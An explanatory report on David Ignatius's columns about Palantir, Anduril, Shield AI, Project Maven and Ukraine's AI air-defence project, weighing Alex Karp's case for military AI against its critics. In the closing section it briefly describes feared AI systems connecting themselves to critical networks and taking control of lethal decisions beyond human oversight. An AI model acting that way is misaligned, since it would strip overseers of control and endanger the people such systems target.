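# David Ignatius on Palantir, Alex Karp and defense-technology start-ups in AI warfare

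## Ignatius, the companies and their route into the Pentagon

David Ignatius is an American journalist and novelist who writes a foreign affairs column for The Washington Post. From 2018 onward he wrote there about a change in how the United States equips its armed forces, as young technology companies began to win work that had long gone to a few old weapons makers. The most important of these companies here are Palantir Technologies, Anduril Industries and Shield AI. Palantir, whose chief executive is Alex Karp, sells software that combines scattered data for soldiers and intelligence officers. Anduril and Shield AI also write software, and they build the drones that run on it. Ignatius saw the companies' products at work and was impressed, but he also wrote that he worried about where the technology might lead.

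### The columnist

Ignatius came to the subject from a career around the national-security establishment. He covered the CIA, the Justice and State Departments and the Middle East for The Wall Street Journal, according to Aspen Security Forum's short biography, *David Ignatius*. He joined The Post in 1986, became its foreign editor in 1990 and began his column in 1998, though the International Center for Journalists' profile, *David Ignatius, The Washington Post*, dates the first column to January 1999. He has also written twelve spy novels, from *Agents of Innocence* (1987) to *Phantom Orbit* (2024). He was still a Post columnist in late 2026, as RealClearPolitics' *Ukraine, Russia and the Need for De-Escalation* (2026) links to a column of his from November 19 of that year.

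Ignatius's columns mix reporting with opinion, often in the same paragraph. He travels to watch a demonstration or attend a conference, quotes the people he met there, and then says what he thinks should happen. In a November 2018 column, for example, he reported that protests by Google's staff had pushed the company out of a Pentagon project, and a few lines later wrote that Microsoft had "bravely" offered to sell its technology to the military.

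His main columns on the subject are these:

- August 2018: *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers*, on cheap autonomous systems as a threat to aircraft carriers. The Post's own headline, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *The US Is Losing Its 'Sputnik Moment' To China*, was about a Chinese threat that a carrier can't stop.
- November 6, 2018: *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.*, on weak American coordination in AI.
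- May 12, 2020: a column on Christian Brose's book *The Kill Chain*, preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles.
- June 2021: *In Warfare, the Future is Now*, on demonstrations by Shield AI and Anduril.
- December 19, 2022: *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*, the first half of a two-part report. Accounts of its contents below are second-hand, from other writers.
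- December 2022: *A "Good" War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk*, the second half.
- April 2024: Ignatius (2024) on software that steers Ukrainian drones around Russian jammers and air defenses.
- June 4, 2024: *The Pentagon is learning how to change at the speed of war*, on the jolt that Ukraine gave to American weapons buying.

Brose appears in three of the eight, in different jobs. In August 2018 he was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Ignatius quoted his complaint that the Pentagon bought a few expensive crewed machines when it needed many cheap, expendable ones. By June 2021 he was chief strategy officer of Anduril, which makes the expendable kind, and he handed Ignatius the goggles for a demonstration. Ignatius told his readers about both jobs, but the argument they had first heard from a congressional aide now came from an executive whose company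 sold such machines.

### What the companies sell

Palantir's main military business is data fusion, which combines satellite images, drone video, reports and other data into one searchable picture. For example, a satellite might photograph a truck beside a wood at dawn. An hour later, a drone films a truck on a nearby road, and a scout reports one in writing in the same area. If these records sit in separate systems, nobody may ever compare them. Fusion software compares the times, places and descriptions, identifies that all three records probably show the same truck, and puts one mark on a map, linked to the records. An officer then decides whether to keep watching, do nothing or attack.

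The match is an inference, and there may have been two trucks. To catch such an error, the officer would probably need access to the underlying records and time to read them.

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting platform, applies the same method to a whole theater of war. It drew on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications in the 2026 Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also covers more of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes a system that can generate targets, work out which weapon is best placed to hit each, and assess the result.

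The Economist reports that Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, cited a study in which Palantir's system let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. The study is classified and O'Callaghan helped build the system, so outsiders have to take the figure largely on trust. The figure also measures only the labor saved in planning, not the quality of the plans.

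Like Palantir's software, Anduril's Lattice fuses data from many sensors. A user can ask where an object was half an hour ago or where it will probably go next. But Anduril also makes hardware. The Spectator lists small, large, reusable and underwater drones, as well as drones that attack other drones, all tied to Lattice. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset, founded the company in 2017 with backing from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. In his pitch to Ignatius, Brose said one person could operate many machines, whereas the services then needed many people to operate one.

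Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, co-founded Shield AI after returning from Afghanistan in 2015. His unit had taken casualties there in an operation where he could not target a hostile building because he did not know whether civilians were inside. The company's Nova quadcopter, less than a foot square, flies through a building and maps it room by room. Its program, Hivemind, runs on the drone and needs no link to a distant server, which matters because an enemy would probably jam the link. CSIS's *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), an interview with another co-founder, shows the company still making the case for autonomy at the Pentagon four years after Ignatius's column.

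A person using Palantir's product reads a picture on a screen and acts on it, while Hivemind moves the Nova drone from room to room without anyone steering it. The Nova that Ignatius watched searched an empty warehouse and came back with a map. Navigating without a human does not make it an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision.

### Palantir's way in

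The CIA was Palantir's first client, a role Karp discussed in a 2023 conversation at Davos published by the World Economic Forum. According to Ignatius, the agency's difficulty after the attacks of September 11, 2001, was that its data was often kept in separate compartments and hard to share. News reports have often credited Palantir's software with helping to find Osama bin Laden, but the company will not confirm this.

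Palantir found it harder to sell to the Army. Most major US weapons contracts go to prime contractors, which are large, established companies such as Lockheed Martin. The Nation (2025) describes contracts written to favor these companies, which have many lawyers and know how to handle government paperwork. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for refusing to consider it for a large data-processing contract. Palantir won, and The Nation credits the victory with making later Defense Department awards possible.

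Ashton Carter, defense secretary under President Obama, had set up an office called DIUX, with branches in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin, to buy from start-ups. It negotiated 60 contracts. A former partner in the office warned at the conference Ignatius attended that by August 2018 DIUX had slowed because it lacked money and bureaucratic support. Spending also favored established contractors. Ignatius cited a National Science Foundation estimate that major systems took 81 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget in fiscal 2015.

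Two years after the lawsuit, the Army began working with Palantir and other companies on Army Vantage, a program to combine its own records. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, was frustrated that he could not easily find out which units were ready to fight. Vantage applied data fusion to routine administration, so that a commander could look up a unit's soldiers, their skills, and its weapons and ammunition in one place. Ignatius wrote that questions that had once taken weeks to answer now took seconds. Palantir's technicians had shown him an unclassified version, and Milley had sent him a supportive but general email. This is decent evidence that the product worked in a demonstration, but weaker evidence of what it did for the Army day to day. The article attributes the program to Milley's impatience and does not mention Palantir's lawsuit against the Army.

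### Google leaves Project Maven

The other route ran through Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone surveillance video with AI. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls Maven the military's first deep-learning system in operational use. Deep learning passes data through many layers of processing to tell one kind of object from another. Ignatius compared it to face recognition, with a Russian T-72 tank in place of the face.

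Google was at first the leading contractor on Maven. In 2018 its employees signed a letter against the work, and on June 1 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Ignatius later wrote that Google "had to withdraw," which makes the exit sound more abrupt than letting a contract lapse. Fortune (2023) says Maven used AI to refine drone strikes, while CNAS says it classified images. These descriptions are compatible, since identifying a tank in a video is an early step in the kill chain. Much of the dispute was about how much responsibility someone bears for supplying only that step.

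The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews with senior officials, found a Defense Department "reeling from being spurned by a tech giant." Ignatius traced technology workers' reluctance partly to Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, after which companies grew nervous about looking too cooperative. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in 2025 that plenty of people in Washington had made a point, over the previous 20 years, of how much they hated Silicon Valley.

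Palantir replaced Google, as Fortune recounts, and the project grew. By late 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was supervising it, and companies competed every month to supply the most accurate detection models. One model might be better at spotting a tank under snowy firs, while another might be better at spotting one in a swampy field. The Pentagon usually buys weapons meant to last 30 years, and Ignatius thought the monthly turnover was a revolution in itself.

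Press accounts often use the name Maven for both Project Maven, the government program, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of it. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* lists uses of "Maven, or earlier iterations" that include strikes on al-Shabab in Somalia, a civilian rescue operation in Afghanistan in 2021, and the planning of strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Some of those uses may have involved quite different software. In April 2025, NATO signed a deal to buy Maven.

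Officers took the technology with them when they changed posts. In 2020 Major General Christopher Donahue commanded the 82nd Airborne Division, part of the XVIII Airborne Corps under Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla. Both men worked with Palantir and other companies on using data in combat. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Donahue moved up to lead the corps, which shifted its forward headquarters to Wiesbaden, Germany. Kurilla took over Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, and used it to test new technology.

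### Anduril's agreement of March 2026

Anduril's first government work was border surveillance, and by 2021 it had sold Lattice to Customs and Border Protection and to the Pentagon. In April 2024, Anduril and one other company won the contract to build a prototype of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a combat drone. Fair Observer notes that they beat three of the largest established contractors.

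In March 2026, Anduril reached a far larger agreement with the Army. Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, suggested that defense start-ups might look back on that month as when their dealings with the military became serious, after years of limited pilot projects. An army can use a pilot to test whether a product works, but an agreement on this scale makes the start-up a regular supplier and leaves the buyer more exposed if the start-up fails to deliver.

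The ceiling on such a contract is the most the government may spend under it, which can be far more than the government has committed to pay, usually by placing separate orders. Suppose the Army signs an agreement with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years and orders $200 million of equipment in the first. Headlines will report the $10 billion, but the company has sold only $200 million of goods, and the rest depends on later budgets and on whether the Army still wants the product. Palantir's numbers can be unclear in the same way. GZERO Media describes the Maven Smart System as a $1.3 billion piece of software, but that total does not separate what the Pentagon has spent from what it is allowed to spend.

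## What Ignatius saw and why he was impressed

Ignatius based his case for these companies less on their contracts than on what he saw their products do. In 2021 he stood outside a warehouse while a small drone searched it, and tried on goggles in a Washington office. In 2022 he watched Ukrainian recruits train in Britain, and in January 2026 he visited Kyiv, where the defense minister signed an agreement with Palantir minutes after talking to him. His claims grew over those years. He first argued that autonomous machines could keep American soldiers safer, and by 2026 he thought AI might let Ukraine fight on indefinitely.

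### The warehouse and the goggles

*In warfare, the future is now* appeared in late May 2021, shortly before the June reprint. Ignatius was outside an empty brick warehouse in Alexandria, Virginia, and asked readers to imagine that it was an enemy command center. The task was to find out who was inside without getting shot. Jack Ambridge, a former Air Force special tactics officer who worked for Shield AI, took the Nova quadcopter out of his backpack and launched it. It rose to the nearest open window, flew in, and came out several minutes later with a map and images showing that nobody was there.

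Ignatius thought the real breakthrough was that Hivemind ran on the drone itself, so an enemy had no radio link to jam. Tseng (2021) had made a similar argument that March in *Defense Department Must Invest in the Right Kind of AI*, warning that American drones were vulnerable because they relied on GPS and communications. Tseng had a commercial interest in the argument, but Ignatius later described Ukrainian drones that had to weave between Russian jammers.

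The demonstration was easier than the problem that had led Tseng to start the company. In Afghanistan he had needed to know whether the people in a hostile building were civilians. The test in an empty warehouse could show whether a drone can find its way around, but not whether the software, or a soldier looking at the images, can tell a family from a group of fighters. Ignatius wrote that Shield AI's systems were already in use in combat locations abroad, but he did not report how they had performed.

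Anduril's demonstration, in an office in downtown Washington, addressed how to guard a post without sending soldiers out to man checkpoints and look for threats, work in which they regularly die. Through Brose's goggles, Ignatius saw live three-dimensional terrain from the company's test range in Southern California. He picked out a suspicious object and asked Lattice where it had been over the previous two hours and where it would go next. Lattice showed him earlier imagery of the object and plotted its likely path.

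A system can show where a truck was two hours ago if it recorded the truck and matched it between the old images and the new ones. It has to estimate where the truck will be in half an hour. If the truck has followed a road at 30 miles an hour, a reasonable guess puts it 15 miles farther on, but the guess fails if the driver stops. Ignatius did not report how often Lattice's predictions came true, and he saw them on a range that Anduril controlled.

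Still, the product addressed a real problem, since without software to sort the feeds, someone has to watch every new camera. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told the venture capital firm a16z that AI would add the most value in war by dealing with scale, because the number of sensors was going "through the roof."

Ignatius concluded from the demonstrations that machines could do jobs that get soldiers killed, that they would cost far less than aircraft carriers and fighter jets, and that one person could run many of them. He gave no price for the Nova or Lattice, so his argument about cost rested on the comparison with carriers and jets. The comparison has some force, because a navy can send more drones after losing a few from a swarm, but losing a carrier also means losing its crew and aircraft. Brose, by then Anduril's president, was still making the argument in May 2026, when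 he told the columnist Ross Douthat, as AlterNet reported, that the assumptions now evident in war were "almost the opposite" of those behind the American military.

The older companies were also working on autonomy. Ignatius described Squad X, an experiment by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that used self-steering ground and air vehicles to give a 12-member Marine squad and its leader a better view of their surroundings. Lockheed Martin led the work, and BAE Systems was building the AI to fuse the sensor data. The example makes it harder to read the column as a simple contest between inventive start-ups and sluggish prime contractors.

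Ignatius's main caution was that the first advantage, risking fewer of one's own soldiers, would raise the risk of conflict by making attacks easier and less bloody for the attacker. He added that America's potential adversaries were fielding such systems faster than the Pentagon could keep up. That is a reason to hurry, which conflicts with his first warning. He ended by calling it encouraging that people like Tseng and Brose had turned their frustration with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan into new systems. He also introduced the Nova as part of the world of "autonomous weapons," although it carried no weapon and attacked nothing.

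### Software and trenches

In Ukraine, Ignatius could write about a war instead of a demonstration. In December 2022 he published his two-part report on what he called the "algorithm war," meaning fighting in which software analyzes sensor data and helps choose targets. The Economist's *AI-wielding tech firms are giving a new shape to modern warfare* (2023) reported that Anduril was also providing autonomous systems to Ukraine, and that investors had valued the company at $8.5 billion in December 2022.

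This report's account of the first part, *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*, is second-hand. In the second part, Ignatius recalled describing a "stunning high-tech arsenal" in the first. Separately, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses a Palantir product called MetaConstellation to gather and display data on enemy positions and equipment from commercial satellites, drones and other sensors. This confirms that Ukraine had data-fusion software from Palantir. The claim in Ignatius's headline, that algorithms changed the course of the war, is much stronger, and testing it would require separating their effect from that of Western weapons, Russian mistakes and Ukrainian soldiers.

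Ignatius opened the second part with those soldiers. At a camp in northeastern England, instructors had dug 300 yards of muddy trenches, four feet deep, across a freezing hillside. Recruits who had never been in battle spent 48 hours in them, sometimes with simulated artillery fire overhead and rotting animal flesh nearby to prepare them for the smell of death. They trained for five weeks before going to the front. Some were accountants, cooks or college students. Brigadier Justin Stenhouse, who oversaw the training for the British Ministry of Defence, compared the front line to Passchendaele, a notoriously bloody First World War battle.

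"The digital battlefield has not supplanted the real one," Ignatius wrote. Software can help an army find a Russian gun and choose a weapon to hit it, but soldiers still have to hold the trenches. Even so, he thought the recruits should take comfort in having more technological support than any soldiers before them. He reported no recruit or instructor at the camp who shared this view, and in this half of the report he gave no example of software saving an infantryman's life.

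Most of the rest of the article was about how the Pentagon got the tools in time. When Russia invaded, the Army already had working software and commanders who had used it, thanks to earlier trials with the 82nd Airborne Division. The 82nd moved to forward quarters near Rzeszow, Poland, close to the Ukrainian border. If the Army had waited for a finished system before letting soldiers use it, they would have been learning it during the war. The experiments continued elsewhere. In October 2022, Central Command appointed its first chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore.

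Ignatius drew his other argument about procurement from Project Maven's monthly contest among detection models. These models learn from example images and can become less accurate when real scenes stop resembling them, for instance after the first snow or when the enemy changes its camouflage. With a monthly contest, the government can replace a model that has become less accurate, and a company that loses can try again the next month, whereas a military that buys a weapon to last 30 years chooses only once in that time.

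Ignatius's comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it should. Tanks and ships are built of steel and last for decades, but an army can keep a tank for 30 years and replace its software many times. It would be fairer to compare Maven's models with the software in older weapons. His account of the contest also came from an unnamed technology executive, who may have had a stake in it. But his point is sound, since a targeting model bought once and kept for years would soon be out of date as the enemy changed.

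He had shown sympathy for small suppliers before. When he interviewed Tseng, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Michèle Flournoy (a former Pentagon official) for the newspaper's events series, he spoke of the "sometimes-overwhelming world of Pentagon procurement," according to Washington Post Live's *Transcript*. Flournoy's firm, WestExec Advisors, tried to help smaller technology companies sell to the Pentagon.

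Ukrainian officials told Ignatius that they also wanted Palantir's software for peacetime work, such as repairing the electrical grid, exposing corruption and managing reconstruction. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, wrote to him that Ukraine should become the world's "mil-tech valley." Ignatius admired the ambition but warned that entrepreneurs and authoritarian governments could misuse the same technology.

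By April 2024 Ignatius was describing software that guided attacks deep inside Russia. The blogger Low (2024), in *How Ukraine's Tech Army Is Taking the Fight To Russia*, reproduced his account of one flight. The drone swung in a semicircle around one air-defense zone and then another, zigzagged between jammers and hit its target. Ukraine had learned to get its drones past Russian defenses but was still struggling to stop Russia's.

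### Dataroom

Ignatius went to Kyiv in January 2026, during a Russian campaign against Ukraine's power supply. The German political foundation KAS reported that attacks on December 6, 13 and 18 had done lasting damage to the energy system and left households in several regions without electricity. It was 10 degrees Fahrenheit on the Saturday night he described. His column came out on January 20, and Foreign Policy also ran its opening under the title *Frigid Kyiv Kindles a High-Tech Plan to Keep Russia at Bay* (2026). Low (2026) reposted the full text in *Ukraine, Palantir Partner On "Unconquerable" War-Changing AI Air Defense*.

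He had traveled with Louis Mosley, the Palantir executive vice president in charge of the company's work in Ukraine. On January 18, Fedorov, who was by then defense minister, signed the agreement to build Dataroom, a project to train air-defense AI on data from the war. The Ukrainian partner was Brave1, a government-backed organization that develops military technology with private companies. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov that July, and in September *Palantir-sjefen hjelper Fedorov* (Poensgen, 2026) reported that Fedorov was to work with Palantir.

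Ignatius wrote in the column that Ukraine had fought Russia to a stalemate on the ground and that its biggest weakness was in the air. He argued that Vladimir Putin hoped to freeze Ukrainians into giving up. If cheap interceptors could protect the cities through another winter, that plan would fail, and Putin might reconsider the war. Andrii Hrytseniuk, Brave1's chief executive, told Ignatius that the aim was less to win than to become "unconquerable."

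Ukrainian officials and Ignatius described a process that worked roughly like this:

1. Soldiers and sensors record Russian drones in flight. Ignatius wrote of millions of pieces of sensor data and imagery from four years of war. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* mentions ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers.
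2. The project sorts this material into datasets. They cover different targets, weather, times of day and types of sensor, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. A model that had seen Shaheds only on clear afternoons might miss one in fog at night.
3. A Ukrainian company applies for access and passes a security check. It then works inside a closed environment that runs on Palantir's software.
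4. The company trains its own model there. In the usual method, the model guesses what is in each image, the training program compares the guess with the right answer, and it adjusts the model to reduce the error. The company then tests the model, ideally on images it has not seen.
5. The finished model goes into an interceptor drone. The drone's camera or heat sensor picks up an object, the model identifies it as a Shahed, and the drone steers toward it and destroys it.

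Palantir therefore supplied the platform, while Ukrainian companies were to build both the models and the drones. Brave1 announced that Dataroom was open on January 20, two days after the agreement was signed. The ministry's announcement described datasets that already existed, so much of the preparation had presumably happened earlier.

The data was so sensitive that at first only Ukrainian companies could use it. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* raised the possibility of later sharing battle-tested algorithms with allies. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that on March 12 Fedorov went further and offered millions of drone videos and other battlefield data to allied countries as well as Ukrainian firms.

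Ignatius also wrote that the AI would predict Russian attacks. The two official launch announcements cover detection and interception but not prediction. But Fedorov had earlier said he hoped to make Ukraine the first country able to predict and neutralize enemy attacks with AI, according to NV's *Ukraine plans AI air defense to stop Russia's terror*.

Fedorov wanted autonomy because of the number of targets. That January, Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said Russia could build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, Gosselin-Malo reported. If 300 arrive within two hours and a person needs ten minutes to guide an interceptor into each, one operator can handle 12, so the defense needs 25 skilled operators even if nobody misses. If software flies the final approach and each operator can supervise four interceptors at once, seven operators are enough.

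An interceptor that finds, identifies and destroys a target by itself is an autonomous weapon. Its intended targets are uncrewed machines, which removes much of the usual moral objection. The remaining danger is a mistake, such as an attack on a crewed aircraft.

### The figures and the forecast

Ignatius supported his case with a run of statistics, but he tied only some of them to a named official or organization.

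| Subject | Figure in the January 2026 column | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies making small drones | 7 when the war began, 70 a year later, 500 in January 2026 | Andrii Hrytseniuk of Brave1 |
| Companies developing ground vehicles | 280 | Nobody named |
| Strikes made by drones | Nearly 90 percent, against almost none in 2022 | Nobody named |
| Defense manufacturing capacity | $1 billion in 2022, an estimated $35 billion in 2025 | Brave1 |
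| Price of an Octopus interceptor | A few thousand dollars | Nobody named |
| Octopus's ability to hit Shaheds "reliably" | No hit rate given | Unnamed Ukrainian officials |

NV printed $25 billion for the 2025 manufacturing capacity, probably by mistake, since Ignatius wrote that capacity had grown 35-fold and the headline of an admiring commentary at 19FortyFive gives $35 billion. The figures for companies and capacity came from the organization whose job was to make the industry grow. The share of strikes may also be misleading, because a strike by a small drone and a barrage of shells may do very different amounts of damage.

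Hrytseniuk described the economics of the Octopus as trading pawns for rooks. The interceptor has a radius of nearly 200 kilometers and costs much less than a Shahed. But the cost of each kill is the interceptor's price divided by the share of interceptors that hit. At an assumed price of $3,000, an interceptor that hits one time in three costs $9,000 per kill, and one that hits one time in ten costs $30,000. Better recognition software could lower the cost per kill by raising the hit rate without adding much to the price. Even an expensive kill may be worth it if the Shahed was heading for a power station.

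Ignatius wrote that Ukraine fought a nightly battle against as many as 1,000 missiles and drones. That number can only have been a peak. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research center, cites Ukrainian air force estimates of 1,017 drones and 37 missiles for the whole week of January 13 to 20, or about 150 a day. Ukraine reported destroying 807 of the drones and 18 of the missiles. That left more than 200 drones, so he was right that air defense was a serious weakness.

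Ignatius predicted that if the Dataroom effort worked as planned, Ukraine would have "the framework for a nationwide system of autonomous air-defense missiles" six months later (July 20, 2026, counting from publication). He added that this system "could finally make Ukraine's cities safe from Russian attack."

"Framework" is vague, since it might mean a national network of sensors and launchers or just a shared software platform. Elsewhere in the column, Ignatius was less cautious. He wrote that Ukraine would "soon deploy" the new interceptors, and near the end he referred to "Ukraine's new network of AI-driven air defenses" as if it already existed. Kohanets's *Ukraine and Palantir Aim to Build a Nationwide AI Air-Defense Framework* also dropped some of the caution, presenting the six months as the project's design goal without the condition.

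Defence Matters, a European defense site, objected that Dataroom is a platform for training algorithms, not a national shield, and that its official description set no deadline for deployment. It also pointed out that the interceptors under discussion were small drones, suited to slow targets like the Shahed but unable to stop cruise or ballistic missiles. This is a strong objection to the promise of safe cities, because those missiles would still get through even if Dataroom worked perfectly.

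But Ignatius had some grounds for thinking on a national scale. Fedorov said that same week that his ministry's task was to build an anti-drone dome over Ukraine. On January 19, Zelensky named a new deputy air force commander, Pavlo Yelizarov, to develop the smaller air defenses. Cheap drones could also help indirectly against missiles, because each Shahed that an Octopus brings down saves Ukraine from firing a scarce and expensive air-defense missile at it.

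## Karp's case and the dispute over private power

Dataroom put software from an American company at the center of Ukraine's plan to protect its cities. Karp thinks democracies need far more such partnerships, and he has argued in print since 2023 that software engineers have a duty to join them. Ignatius also believed that private companies gave the West an edge in war, but he thought that edge depended on the values of the people who ran them. Other writers object to companies having such power at all, whatever their chief executives believe.

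### Karp's argument

Karp compared AI with the atomic bomb in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), an essay for The New York Times, and rejected calls to pause its development. He made much the same case in *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. It runs roughly as follows:

1. America's rivals will build AI weapons whether or not America does.
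2. Free societies can deter those rivals only with a credible threat of force, and in this century that force will depend on software.
3. The engineers best able to write the software owe their success to the United States, which protected them and gave them the conditions to build their companies.
4. They should therefore help to defend it.

Karp borrowed the second step of his case from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how threats work. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," Schelling wrote. A threat can succeed without anyone firing a shot if the other side believes it, so Karp can present new weapons as a way to keep the peace. Karp and Zamiska complained that the Pentagon was spending far too little on them. It had asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 percent of its proposed $886 billion budget. They called for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime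 program that built the atomic bomb.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a description of China and Russia, but it does not show that America should build every weapon a rival might. States have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that each could have built, and Karp does not discuss in his essay whether they could do so here. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the book's goal of "exclusive control" over the most sophisticated battlefield AI. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*, Hartung (2025) asked how America would keep such control, given that nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Karp could answer that rivals will build only inferior versions, but he would then have to explain why.

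The third premise seems weaker. Karp was angry that engineers would write software to place advertisements but not to help the Marines, and he pointed out that people who refuse military work live in a peace that the military protects. They may owe something to the country's defense for that, but it doesn't follow that they must work on weapons when they already pay taxes that fund the armed forces. The complaint also fits the Silicon Valley of 2018 better than that of 2026. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in early 2024, and in the spring of 2026 it and Google were among the companies that agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

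Karp called for weapons with limits. He wanted "moats and guardrails" to restrict how far AI programs could connect themselves to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control, and he wanted the machine to stay "subordinate to its creator."

In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book. Much of it goes well beyond software. In it, the company calls national service a universal duty and says the postwar "neutering" of Germany and Japan should be undone. On engineers' duty, it argues that Marines who want better rifles should get them and that "the same goes for software," even while the country debates whether to fight abroad. Separating the duty to equip troops from the debate over war has some appeal, since Marines do not choose the wars they fight. But targeting software affects which people an army attacks and how quickly,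 so its makers are responsible for more than whether it works.

In March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Karp added a warning to the appeal to duty. He told an a16z conference that if AI companies took away white-collar jobs and also turned on the military, left and right would unite behind nationalizing them. He may be right about the politics, but fear of a government takeover gives a company a reason to cooperate even when it thinks the government is wrong.

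Gioino (2026) explained in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Karp also had a business interest in the quarrel. Palantir's AI platform runs other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and losing Claude would have forced Palantir to rebuild its product in the middle of its contracts. Palantir depended on Anthropic's terms much as an army that uses Palantir's software depends on the terms Palantir sets.

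### Ignatius's condition

In the second half of his December 2022 report, Ignatius wrote that America's freewheeling entrepreneurial culture gave the West a big advantage over China and Russia, "so long as companies and CEOs share the same democratic values" as Western governments. He thought it lucky, "in a sense," that private companies developed most of the West's technology rather than state-owned ones. He and Karp agree on much of this. Like Karp, Ignatius wanted Silicon Valley to work with the Pentagon, and in 2018 he had praised Microsoft for being willing to.

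Ignatius's main example of what could go wrong was Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellites that Ukraine relied on for communications. Ignatius wrote that Musk could cut the connection if he felt underpaid or decided that Ukraine should compromise, and that Musk had briefly threatened to do so that fall. Ignatius also asked what would happen if an entrepreneur decided "to wage a private war," but he gave no example. Starlink is not really one, because Musk's leverage came from being able to cut off service during a war that Ukraine was already fighting.

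Ignatius also feared that authoritarian movements might take over democratic societies and use the technology to control people. He noted that the algorithms Ukraine uses to find Russian soldiers are not very different from the facial recognition China uses to repress its citizens. Data-fusion software that can link three sightings of a truck can also link a protester's face, phone and license plate.

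His last fear was that algorithms would take control, making decisions for reasons they could not explain and at speeds humans could not match. Military competition makes this more likely. If one side's software can fire two seconds after it detects a target, and the other side waits ten more for an officer's approval, the slower side will be tempted to stop requiring approval. Hartung quotes Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, as saying, "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." Karp's guardrails are meant to prevent this, but his first premise, that rivals will not pause, gives generals the same reason to object to waiting for human approval that it gives him to object to a pause in research.

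Ignatius's proposed remedy was constant vigilance and "a broader public debate" about the technology. Karp sounded less patient, writing that America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates." Karp also expected the weapons to deter attacks, while Ignatius had warned in 2021 that they might encourage attacks by sparing the attacker's own soldiers. Both could be right, since a country may hesitate to attack a rival that can hit back with the same weapons but feel freer to attack one that cannot.

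Ignatius did not mention Karp in this half of the report, nor did he discuss whether engineers owe their country a debt. He also did not explain who should judge whether a chief executive meets his condition of holding democratic values, or what a government should do about one who does not. A more serious problem is that, under his condition, executives are compared with Western governments, yet Ignatius feared that authoritarians might one day run such a government. A chief executive who shared that government's values would make things worse.

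### Dependence and profit

In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) focus more on how much armies now need technology companies than on the character of the executives who run them. States have always bought arms from private firms. An army can fire a shell it has bought even if the manufacturer opposes the war, but a company that sells a software platform often keeps control of the code. The army may need the company for updates and repairs, and may struggle to move its data elsewhere. Bienvenue and colleagues argue that this shifts some of the power to make war from the state to companies that answer to investors.

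They also raise a concern about accountability. Suppose officers approve a strike because the software has wrongly matched two trucks, and the strike kills a family. The officers are responsible for the decision, but to learn why the match looked sound, investigators might need the company's code and records, which the company could try to withhold as trade secrets. Voters also can't remove a supplier as they can a defense minister.

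Bienvenue and colleagues also doubt that officers can always judge what salespeople tell them. For example, Palantir's claim that its software drives most of the targeting in Ukraine has received little independent checking. Companies can then use the war to advertise their products as "battle-tested."

The Carnegie analysis gives better evidence of dependence than of harm. Bienvenue and colleagues write that companies tried to shape what intelligence Ukraine looked for, but they describe no case in which Palantir withheld its service or overruled a Ukrainian commander. They also describe a partial remedy in Delta, a battle-management system that Ukraine built itself. Delta began as a digital map and grew until most of the military used it. A government with a working alternative can bargain harder with its suppliers. But Ukraine later chose Palantir for Dataroom, so it evidently hasn't found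 it practical to build everything itself.

The other main charge is that Karp profits from the threat he describes. Meyer (2023) made this charge in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, the day after the Times essay appeared. He accepted that China's military AI might justify closer ties between the Pentagon and technology companies, but wrote that "the knockout evidence isn't public." He also warned that companies tied to the US military could lose the trust of customers in Europe if relations with Washington worsened.

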